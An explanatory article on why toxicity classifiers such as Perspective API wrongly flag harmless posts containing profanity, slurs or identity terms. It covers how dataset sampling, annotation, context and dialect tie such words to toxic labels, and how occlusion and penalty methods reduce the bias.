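# Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless posts that contain slurs, swear words or identity terms, and how counterexamples are used to correct them

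## Toxicity classifiers and the words that mislead them

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how toxic a text is and flags it when the score passes a set threshold. News sites and forums use these classifiers to screen more comments than their moderators could read, and AI developers use them to clean the training data for language models. A well-documented weakness of these classifiers is that they react to particular words, often regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

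Toxicity classifiers can give high scores to harmless posts that contain swear words or identity terms. In 2017 a reporter tested Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It rated "This is f*cking awesome" 98% toxic and "This is awesome" 3%, according to Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017). Lucy Vasserman's *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides on Jigsaw's research, showed that a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82 out of 1.

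Neither post attacks anyone. The swear word raises the first post's toxicity score, and the names of two social groups raise the second's. Words with this effect are called trigger words. Classifiers learn to associate them with toxicity because they appear disproportionately often in the toxic part of the training data.

### From text to flag

Perspective's only input is a short text. It does not take into account who wrote a comment, whom it addresses or what came before it, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity, plus separate numbers for narrower attributes. On Vasserman's slides, "Shut up. You're an idiot!" gets 0.9 for toxicity, 0.4 for insult and 0.1 for threat.

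The score has no effect until someone picks a threshold. A plugin from The Coral Project, which makes software for comment sections, rejects any comment that Perspective scores above 0.8, unless the site changes that default. At 0.8, the plugin would reject the film festival announcement but allow two other harmless sentences on the slides: "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" (0.52) and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" (0.46). At 0.5, it would also reject the sentence about transgender people.

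Counting a classifier's mistakes requires comparing its flags with human judgments. The example here uses 10,000 comments, 9.6% of them toxic, which matches the share in a set of Wikipedia discussion comments that Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used for testing in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The split between flagged and unflagged comments is invented for illustration.

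| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, in people's judgment | 800 (true positives) | 160 (false negatives) | 960 |
| Non-toxic, in people's judgment | 452 (false positives) | 8,588 (true negatives) | 9,040 |

A false positive is a non-toxic post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a toxic post that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic posts that the classifier flags, here 452 out of 9,040, or 5%. It is easy to confuse this with the share of flagged posts that are non-toxic, which is 452 out of 1,252, or 36%. The second figure is much higher because non-toxic posts far outnumber toxic ones.

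An overall false positive rate can also hide where the errors fall. Suppose 400 of the 9,040 non-toxic comments contain a swear word and the classifier flags 240 of those. The false positive rate is then 60% for harmless comments with swearing and about 2.5% for the other harmless comments. Researchers who study trigger words therefore calculate the rate separately for posts that contain them.

Researchers disagree about what the score means. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities, so a text at 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than a text at 0.5, but not necessarily nastier. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment sections. The two descriptions are closer than they look,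 because a score can be accurate on an even mix and too high where toxic comments are rarer. If a score of 0.8 is accurate on the even mix, the odds that the comment is toxic are 4 to 1. Where only 9.6% of comments are toxic, those odds are multiplied by 0.096/0.904, which gives about 0.42 to 1, or a probability of about 30%.

### When harmless swearing counts as an error

Whether "This is f*cking awesome" is a false positive depends on the site's rules. A forum for adults may want to keep out only hostility, while a children's forum may also want to keep out swearing, in which case flagging the sentence is correct. Some tools, such as Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, let the site choose by returning separate scores for toxic content and profanity. But it is hard to think of a sensible rule that would forbid the film festival announcement.

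Researchers' labels depend on rules of this kind, and the rules differ. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic language as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion, which hardly fits a cheerful swear word. But Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw gave its annotators a looser definition than its public one, under which rudeness alone was enough for the label, whether or not anyone would leave. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) goes further and uses "toxic" for any text with vulgar or profane language, even if it is neither abusive nor hateful, so the 98% score was right by that definition.

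Neighbouring labels such as "offensive", "abusive" and "hate speech" are also used inconsistently. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, treats offensive language as the broadest category. Abusive language adds a strong element of intent, and hate speech falls under both. Datasets do not reliably follow this scheme. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), Founta, Djouvas and colleagues complained that earlier work used such labels interchangeably or chose them without explanation, and they ran several trial rounds to find labels that annotators could tell apart. Yet their resulting definition of "abusive", as quoted in *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018), covers rude language with profanity that shows "intense emotion". That is broad enough to include plain exasperation,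 and *To Target or Not to Target* (2020) gives "i'm f*cking done" as a tweet labelled "abusive" in this dataset.

Other labelling schemes have no category for harmless swearing. *Define Your Terms* (2024) collects several definitions, including one that counts a post as not offensive only if it contains no profanity. The instructions to language models in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets for African languages, similarly describe neutral text as containing no bad language. A classifier that flags cheerful swearing after training on such labels has learned them correctly. If the result is unwelcome, the problem is the labels, or the decision to use them on a site with a different rule.

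Hate speech is the narrowest of the four terms. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, define it as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. They collected tweets containing words from a lexicon compiled to find hate speech, and had at least three people label each one. By majority vote, only 5% of the 24,802 tweets were hate speech, while 76% were offensive but not hate speech.

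### Three kinds of trigger word

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, sort trigger words into three groups: hateful words, profane words, and words that are neither but often appear in toxic posts.

- **Identity terms** are descriptive words for social groups, such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim". They are not insults in themselves, but people who attack a group usually name it.
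- **Slurs** are words that attack a group. Some of them are reclaimed slurs, which members of the group use among themselves to express pride or closeness. Zhou and colleagues give "queer" and "n*gga" as examples.
- **General profanity** covers swear words with no tie to any group, such as "f*ck" and "sh*t". People often use these to stress a feeling or to show that they are on familiar terms.

These categories overlap. Dixon and colleagues list "queer" as an ordinary identity term, though it can also be a slur. Slurs are the hardest category to judge from the text alone because so much depends on who is speaking. Davidson and colleagues point out that some African Americans use "n*gga" in everyday conversation online and that many users quote rap lyrics full of slurs. The judgment also depends on the rule being applied. Welbl and colleagues decided that text from a language model should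 not contain even reclaimed slurs, since a model doesn't belong to any group that could reclaim them.

A post can contain a trigger word or not, and can be toxic or not, which gives four combinations. Motherboard's tests happen to include examples of all four for swear words, if one accepts the article's view that a polite insult to women is toxic.

| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| With a swear word | "F*ck off": 100% | "This is f*cking awesome": 98% |
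| Without a swear word | "Women are not as smart as men": 4% | "This is awesome": 3% |

The scores vary by row when they should vary by column. The crude rule "swear word means toxic" would produce nearly the same table. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works on most of the training data but fails when the usual pattern doesn't hold. A reporter picked these sentences by hand, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

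The shortcut fails in two of the four cells. In the lower left, it misses toxic posts that avoid the expected words. Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier passed a tweet that contained no slur or swear word but denied that anyone except Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive in the United States. In the upper right, the shortcut flags harmless posts that contain the expected words. The same classifier mislabelled a tweet by a gay man delighted that an openly queer actor had landed a leading role.

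Posts in the upper right cell are counterexamples because they contain a trigger word, but people have judged them non-toxic. They are useful for training because a classifier that relies on the shortcut mislabels them, while more posts like "F*ck off" would only reinforce that shortcut.

### Perspective API, the standard tool until the end of 2026

Much of the evidence about trigger words concerns Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw launched in 2017. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, many news sites had by then shut down their comment sections because sorting the comments took too much money and labour. Perspective was free and fast, and it eventually covered 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their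 comment systems.

Researchers came to depend on Perspective as well. In the same survey, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it or compared other systems against it, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate such models. The remaining 18 critiqued it.

The service will end on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not provide direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Open classifiers and language models used as moderators are the obvious candidates to replace it.

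Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without giving users access to earlier versions, so even before the closure, nobody outside the company could consult the model behind the scores that Motherboard published in 2017. The closure makes this problem permanent for researchers. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, but nobody will be able to test the classifier on new sentences.

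### What false positives cost

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the site does next. Dixon and colleagues consider a classifier that scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold. If the site deletes flagged comments, people can no longer easily discuss subjects in which the word naturally comes up. If moderators check all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner and delay the others. If the moderators publish all comments in one batch, the error may harm no author.

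The most serious consequences of a wrong flag are deletion and suspension, and some groups face them more than others. Zhou and colleagues note that classifiers commonly flag tweets merely for mentioning a minority group, while similar tweets about a majority group pass. People who respond to abuse are also at risk. Motherboard describes Jewish activists whom Twitter suspended for replying "f*ck off" to antisemitic messages, and a Black mother whom Facebook suspended after she posted copies of racist threats she had received. The article attributes these suspensions to a culture of civility and does not link them to a particular classifier, but a classifier that flagged posts for swear words alone would apply the same policy automatically.

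False positives also affect language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a passage word by word. Welbl and colleagues, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained such a model on web pages, had it continue the openings of passages and scored the results with Perspective. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the continuations but in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5 for toxicity.

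That gap could exist even if the classifier were accurate, because a model trained on the web may well produce real abuse of gay people. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. One person's reading of 50 texts cannot give a precise error rate, but it suggests that a good part of the gap came from false positives.

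The team then trained another model after removing every web page that Perspective scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the pages. This model produced far less text that Perspective rated as toxic. But among the continuations that still scored above 0.5, the share with the word "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2%, and the share with "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Human raters found most of the highest-scoring output of the heavily filtered models harmless. A developer who relied only on the automatic score would still see a toxicity problem and might filter more strictly.

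Stricter filtering also made the model worse at predicting Wikipedia sentences about actors, and the decline was larger for sentences about women than for those about men. Without filtering, the model predicted both almost equally well.

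## How sampling and annotation tie words to the toxic label

Trigger words already predict the toxic label in the training data. Dataset builders must find toxic posts and then get people to label them, and both steps can tie slurs and swear words to the label more closely than everyday usage would. Identity terms can become tied to the label even if nobody searches for them and every label is correct.

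### Searching for rare posts

Toxic posts are rare. Founta and colleagues estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label, so 10,000 random tweets would contain between 10 and 300. Labeling a random sample would mean spending most of the budget on harmless tweets. Researchers therefore look where they expect abuse, usually by searching for particular words.

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on this method. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online collection of hate speech terms, and found 33,458 users. They collected these users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all, and sampled only from tweets that contained a listed term. The sample therefore excluded hateful tweets without a listed term but could include many harmless tweets, partly because Hatebase lists everyday words such as "charlie" and "bird".

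Founta and colleagues tried to limit the distortion. They recorded 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and took 70,000 at random. They added 10,000 tweets that contained at least one offensive word and that a sentiment program rated strongly negative. Annotators chose an abusive or hateful label in about 4% of their judgments on the random tweets and in almost half of their judgments on the added ones.

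The added tweets bring in more swear words, mostly used in a hostile tone. "This is f*cking awesome" would probably fail the sentiment condition, and a politely worded insult would fail the word condition. The procedure therefore adds many toxic examples with swear words, but few harmless examples with them or toxic examples without them.

One way to reduce the bias from keyword sampling is to search for phrases that are not offensive in themselves. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, used "she is", "gun control" and "MAGA", among others, to build the OLID dataset. They wanted about 30% of the tweets to be offensive, and after a trial round they dropped "they are", which had returned only 5.9% offensive tweets. The search with the highest share of offensive tweets, 58.9%, was for those that Twitter's own filter had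 marked as unsafe. If that filter reacted to swear words, this search reintroduced some of the usual bias.

### Keyword intensity and keyword dependence

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, compared the results of these three approaches. They counted the posts containing a keyword, meaning any of 1,532 slurs from Hatebase or 298 swear words from another online dictionary. For OLID they used AbuseEval, which adds labels to the same tweets. They classified all posts as abusive, offensive or normal, counting Founta's spam as normal.

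Keyword intensity is how often slurs and swear words occur in a dataset, measured below as the share of posts with at least one of these words. Keyword dependence is how strongly the presence of these words predicts the label.

| Dataset | Posts with a keyword | Normal posts among those with a keyword | Normal posts among those without | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 31,945 of 99,996 (32%) | 5,517 of 31,945 (17%) | 62,364 of 68,051 (92%) | 0.74 |
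| Davidson | 24,563 of 24,783 (99%) | 3,992 of 24,563 (16%) | 171 of 220 (78%) | 0.15 |
| AbuseEval | 2,054 of 14,100 (15%) | 583 of 2,054 (28%) | 8,877 of 12,046 (74%) | 0.34 |

The last column is the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no properties. Here they are whether a post contains a keyword and whether its label is something other than normal. Let *a* be the number of posts with a keyword that are not normal, *b* the normal posts with a keyword, *c* the posts without a keyword that are not normal, and *d* the normal posts without one. Then

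φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A phi of 0 means that keywords carry no information about the label, and 1 means that they determine it. Yin and Zubiaga report chi-squared instead, which is 57,343 for Founta, 1,831 for AbuseEval and 619 for Davidson. Phi gives a fairer comparison because chi-squared grows with the number of posts, and Founta has four times as many as Davidson. Both measures rank the datasets in the same order.

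Davidson has the weakest dependence even though nearly every post in it has a keyword. Yin and Zubiaga attribute this to the annotation. Davidson and colleagues asked their annotators to consider context, and told them that a word, however offensive, did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. Founta's annotators worked from brief definitions.

The instruction may well have kept the hate speech class small, but it can't explain much of the gap in phi, because it applied only to hate speech and the annotators still labeled most of the tweets offensive. Among posts with a keyword, 16% are labeled normal in Davidson and 17% in Founta, so Davidson's annotators were no more likely to label such a post normal. Some of the posts they labeled normal presumably used the keyword in an unrelated sense, to refer to birds.

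The sampling explains more, because a property that almost every post shares can't do much to separate one label from another. Even if all 220 of Davidson's posts without a keyword had been normal, phi would have reached only 0.21. The odds ratio is less sensitive to this imbalance and ranks the datasets differently. The odds that a post is not normal are 52 times as high with a keyword as without one in Founta, 18 times in Davidson and 7 times in AbuseEval, although the Davidson figure depends on those 220 posts.

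"Weak dependence" in Davidson means that the dataset has few posts without keywords for comparison, and that most of its normal posts are counterexamples if every word on the list counts as a trigger word. It does not mean that the annotators ignored the words. In Davidson, 96% of the normal posts contain a keyword, compared with 8% in Founta and 6% in AbuseEval. A classifier trained on Founta could get most labels right just by checking for keywords, whereas one trained on Davidson would have to learn other features of the normal posts.

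The figures for AbuseEval probably understate both intensity and dependence. Caselli, Basile and colleagues, who created the dataset, read all 4,640 offensive tweets and found a slur or swear word in 66% of them (*I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, 2020). Yin and Zubiaga's word list picked up only 32%. The readers could recognise creative spellings, and they looked up doubtful abbreviations in Urban Dictionary, a crowdsourced dictionary of slang. They did not check the normal tweets in the same way, so the corrected phi cannot be calculated.

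Searching only for slurs and swear words also misses toxic posts. In Founta, 46% of the tweets that annotators labelled hateful contain no such keyword, compared with 13% of those they labelled abusive, the less serious class.

### Labels that follow the words

Some labelling schemes tie swear words to the toxic label by rule, because they have no category for harmless swearing. Zampieri and colleagues used such a scheme. One of their examples of an offensive tweet is by someone celebrating the end of the "WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY F*CKING LIFE". Under this rule, no tweet with a swear word should be labelled normal, so the 583 posts in AbuseEval that contain keywords but are labelled normal are either oversights or tweets in which a listed word has a harmless meaning.

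Caselli and colleagues objected to that rule and went through the offensive tweets again. They used a decision tree to check, among other things, whether the tweet was intelligible and whether the abusive words were only a quotation. When they couldn't tell without the surrounding conversation, they marked the tweet as not abusive, as they did with "I miss you b*tch!!". By this standard, 1,651 of the 4,400 offensive tweets in the training set were not abusive.

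The stricter label of abuse weakens the link between keywords and positive labels. With Zampieri's label, the odds of a positive label are 7 times as high for tweets with a keyword as for those without. With the stricter label, they are 2.7 times as high. Both calculations use the same tweets and keyword list, so the difference comes entirely from the labels. It partly reflects the decision to label unclear tweets as not abusive, which could be wrong for some of them.

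Annotators can also label a post by its words when the labelling rule does not require it. Yin and Zubiaga describe a tweet in the Founta dataset about a person flourishing after cutting ties with certain "n*ggas", a word the tweet's author uses in the reclaimed sense. The annotators labelled it hateful. Davidson's annotators consistently labelled similar tweets "offensive", which is milder but still not "normal". Despite their instructions, they also labelled as hate speech a tweet that called for a boycott over the team name "R*dskins", although its author was using the slur to protest against racism. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the annotators skimmed such tweets and picked out the words.

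Annotators' backgrounds may affect how they label posts. In Founta's project, 48% of annotators came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. Many were probably judging American slang in a second language, where a familiar swear word is easier to spot than a joke. Founta and colleagues did not compare labels by country, so this effect on the labels is a guess.

### What the conversation changes

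Annotators usually see each tweet on its own. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, tested how much this affects the labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled 8,018 tweets from the Founta dataset that replied to or continued a conversation, reading the preceding tweets first. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without the preceding ones. In both rounds, three workers labelled each tweet and the majority label was kept.

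Annotators labelled 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them without the conversation, and 10% when they saw them with it. One tweet, "I'm f*cking hanging up now", sounds like the end of an angry phone call. The previous tweet shows that it is a joking reply to someone who had imagined opening their next call with a sweary complaint about an unanswered email.

The link between swearing and the label weakened even more. Menini and colleagues report a phi coefficient of 0.77 between profanity and the abusive label when workers saw only the tweet, and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. The first figure is close to the 0.74 for the whole Founta dataset, although the word lists differ. If the comparison holds more widely, about half of the correlation in such datasets comes from annotators having to guess and relying on the swear words to do so.

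The share of tweets labeled abusive fell from 20% to 12% when there was one earlier tweet in the conversation. The drop was proportionally larger, from 14% to 6%, when there were six or more.

The study may overstate the effect. By the time Menini and colleagues retrieved the tweets, only 38% of the abusive ones were still online, against 55% of the others. Twitter may have suspended the accounts that posted the worst tweets, which would leave a sample with more jokes and misunderstandings than the original. Menini and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with 250 Wikipedia comments, in which context made comments seem more toxic. That experiment was much smaller and showed annotators only the parent comment and the title of the discussion. But the results still conflict, and on a site where people argue with strangers, context may well reveal more insults than jokes.

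Showing annotators more context creates a problem for classifiers that are given only the text. Two tweets with nearly the same wording can then have different labels because of other tweets that the classifier never receives.

### Who the writer is

A tweet on its own also doesn't show who wrote it, which matters most for words that are harmless within one group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people. Nobody had recorded the writers' dialect, so the researchers estimated it from each tweet's vocabulary.

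In both the Davidson and the Founta datasets, tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to have a toxic label. The correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in Davidson and 0.36 with "abusive" in Founta. For Founta's "hateful" label it was 0.14, and it fell to 0.05 when Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing "n*gga" or its plural. No other single word made so much difference, so the pattern for the other labels is spread over a larger vocabulary.

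They then had five workers judge each of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets under each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third saw the tweet with a note on the author's likely race. All were asked whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in AAE.

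| Information shown | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the ratings for "anyone", but only the information about race did so for "you". The labels therefore depend on information that isn't in the text, and a dataset that omits it will contain more AAE tweets labeled as offensive.

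The experiment does not isolate the effect of knowing the dialect, because the added instructions also told workers that certain words, including "n*gga" and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people say them. Some workers may have just applied this rule. Sap and colleagues note that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, so the "tweet only" ratings are weak evidence of how speakers of the dialect would have judged the same tweets. Which part of the instructions worked matters for the claim that annotators misjudge AAE because they don't know who is speaking, though it may not matter to someone designing an annotation task.

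Annotators' attitudes also influence the labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow basis for estimating the size of this effect in a full dataset, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a majority vote among the annotators who happen to sign up will cancel out the errors.

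### Identity terms take another route

Classifiers also flag identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", because the data contains plenty of insults that use these words but few harmless sentences that do. A rule against profanity doesn't cover these terms, and an annotator who reads "I am a gay man" is unlikely to call it toxic.

Dixon and colleagues counted identity terms in 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in only 0.5% of all comments but in 3% of the toxic ones. If the training comments had the same toxic share as the team's test set, 9.6%, these figures also give the share of comments with the word that were toxic:

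P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The last column below repeats this calculation for other terms. The published frequencies are rounded, so the results for the rarest words are rough.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
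| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

If a word had no connection to toxicity, 9.6% of the comments containing it would be labeled toxic. The rates for "black" and "atheist" are close to that, probably because "black" has many other uses and Wikipedia editors can discuss religion without insulting each other. The rate for "heterosexual" is lower. The rate for "gay" is far higher, because people use the word as an insult and editors writing harmless comments on an encyclopedia's discussion pages rarely need to mention anyone's sexuality.

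Only about 640 of the 127,820 comments contained "gay", and around 270 of those were non-toxic. Fewer than 80 comments contained "queer". Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short harmless sentence such as "I am a gay man" resembles them in both length and vocabulary, and the data contain few harmless examples like it.

The remedies for slurs and swear words would not help much with identity terms. Even if annotators read every conversation and knew every author, a comment that uses "gay" as an insult would still be toxic. Reducing the share of comments containing the word that are toxic requires more harmless examples, which is why Dixon and colleagues added non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles to their training data.

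## How a classifier comes to rely on a single word

Training turns the correlations in a dataset into a rule for scoring new posts. This is easiest to follow in a model whose only input is whether a post contains a keyword. The example below uses the counts that Yin and Zubiaga published for the Founta dataset. They did not fit this model, so the calculations are only an illustration.

### One input and one weight

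Logistic regression converts its inputs into a probability. Let x be 1 if the post contains a keyword and 0 if it doesn't:

P(not normal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx))

The constant b sets the odds that a post without a keyword is toxic, and a keyword adds the weight w to the logarithm of those odds. Because the model has only one yes-or-no input, the best fit matches the odds in the data exactly.

| | Not normal | Normal | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
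|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a keyword | 5,687 | 62,364 | 0.091 | b = −2.39 |
| With a keyword | 26,428 | 5,517 | 4.79 | b + w = 1.57 |

The weight is therefore about 3.96, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 52.5. The model gives every post with a keyword a probability of 83% and every other post a probability of 8%.

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags every post that contains a keyword and no others. It labels 88.8% of posts correctly, compared with 67.9% if every post were labeled normal. Its false positive rate is 8.1% across all normal posts (5,517 of 67,881), but 100% for normal posts that contain a keyword. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because "This is f*cking awesome" and "F*ck off" get the same score.

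The 5,517 counterexamples lower the weight, but not far enough. During training, each post with a keyword raises or lowers the weight by the gap between its label (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. At the fitted weight, a counterexample lowers it by 0.83 and a toxic post raises it by only 0.17, but there are almost five times as many toxic posts, so the changes cancel out. Adding only counterexamples would therefore lower the weight, but adding more of both kinds of post in the same proportions would not change it.

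### Why reading the context does not prevent this

A model whose only input is whether a keyword appears can only classify posts by that keyword. BERT, a neural language model from Google, represents each word based on the words around it, so it could in principle distinguish "f*cking awesome" from "f*cking idiot", but it can still learn something close to flagging every post that contains the keyword.

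Classifiers come to rely on single words partly because frequent words supply so much of the training signal. A keyword appears in 32% of the posts in the Founta dataset, and most of those posts support the association between keywords and toxicity. The contexts that make swearing harmless are much more varied, including enthusiasm, self-mockery, quotation and banter, and each accounts for only some of the counterexamples. Once a model has learned the keyword rule, labelling every counterexample correctly would raise its accuracy by at most 5.5 percentage points.

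Developers normally build a classifier by taking a model pretrained on a large collection of text and fine-tuning it on labelled posts. Yin and Zubiaga argue that the pretrained model already associates slurs and swear words with offensiveness, and that the labels then strengthen that association. They did not measure the two effects separately.

Neural models also pick up much weaker correlations. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tested a model trained to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They gave the model single words as its entire input. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it in the training data with the 50 least tied to it. The predicted probability of the label was 8 to 15 points higher for the strongly tied words, which included ordinary words like "for" and "near". One-word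 inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect within a full sentence may differ.

For toxicity, the most direct evidence comes from Yin and Zubiaga, who trained BERT on three datasets. The model wrongly flagged normal posts with keywords most often on Founta, the most keyword-dependent of the three, and least often on Davidson. The datasets rank in the same order by how much accuracy a classifier could gain from the keyword rule alone, which can be calculated from the published counts.

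| Dataset | Accuracy with one label for every post | Accuracy of the keyword rule | Gain | BERT's errors on normal posts with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 67.9% | 88.8% | 20.9 points | Most frequent |
| AbuseEval | 67.1% | 73.4% | 6.3 points | In between |
| Davidson | 83.2% | 83.7% | 0.5 points | Least frequent |

Founta contains more counterexamples than Davidson, 5,517 against 3,992, so having many of them is not enough to prevent the problem. The problem seems to depend on how much keywords help a classifier predict the labels. In Davidson they hardly help, because almost every post contains one. Most of Davidson's posts are also offensive, which should have made BERT more likely to flag posts, yet it made fewer of these errors. But the datasets also differ in size, topic and labelling rules, and a comparison of only three can't establish that keyword dependence was the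 cause.

Despite Davidson's advantage, BERT sometimes flagged normal posts without keywords after training on it, probably because the dataset has only 171 such posts. On all three datasets, BERT was more likely to miss toxic posts without keywords than to flag harmless posts with keywords, so false positives are the smaller of the shortcut's two problems, at least by this measure.

### Removing a word to see what it does

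Occlusion tests whether a trigger word caused a wrong flag by removing or masking the word and measuring how much the score changes. This is more direct evidence than the flag alone, since something else in the post may have caused it. Motherboard ran an informal test of this kind when it compared "This is f*cking awesome" with "This is awesome".

The result for one sentence depends on the other words in it. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, therefore used a method that averages over many contexts. A language model replaces the words near the target word with other plausible ones. The classifier scores each version twice, once with the target word and once with a mask in its place. The average difference is the word's importance:

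φ(w) = E[s(x) − s(x without w)]

Here s(x) is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". A large positive φ means that the word pushes posts towards "hate" regardless of the words around it.

They applied this to BERT after training it on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. The 20 most important words included several slurs, but also "Jews", "Islam", "Muslim", "Mexican" and "mosques". The list also included "nitrous". BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, so it may have been reacting to the letters that "nitrous" shares with the top-ranked slur.

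To test how this affected harmless text, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles that each contained at least one of 25 identity terms. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. BERT flagged 22% of them.

Masking a word may change the classifier's score merely because a sentence with a gap or a mask in it is unlike the posts on which the classifier was fine-tuned. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by having a language model fill the gaps with ordinary text.

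Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how well 16 variants of such methods find biased predictions in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They swapped one identity term for another, such as "Muslim" for "Christian", and recorded how much the classifier's probability changed. A good method should assign the identity term high importance in the posts where the swap changes the probability most. Occlusion worked best for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model that they prompted to detect hate speech, the best methods measured how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in a word's internal representation.

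The same methods were poor at picking the fairest of several classifiers. Swapping identity terms in a validation set and comparing the scores took less computation and was more reliable. Asking a language model to spot biased predictions also worked badly. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of 4,000 predictions, and swapping the identity terms had changed those 86 less, on average, than the rest.

### Penalising reliance on listed words

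Kennedy and colleagues also used their importance score to change the classifier. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, the sum covers the listed identity terms in a post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because φ averages over contexts, the penalty reduces how much the classifier relies on "Muslim" by itself as evidence of hate, but the classifier can still use the word in combination with its neighbours.

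An alternative is to delete the identity terms from all posts. The table compares the two approaches for BERT trained on the Gab data. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches, precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | New York Times articles flagged | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.2% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
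| Identity terms deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% | 63.4% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 16.8% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 9.9% | 69.4% | 66.7% |

The stronger penalty cut the wrong flags by more than half and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the terms achieved a similar reduction but made the classifier miss more hate speech.

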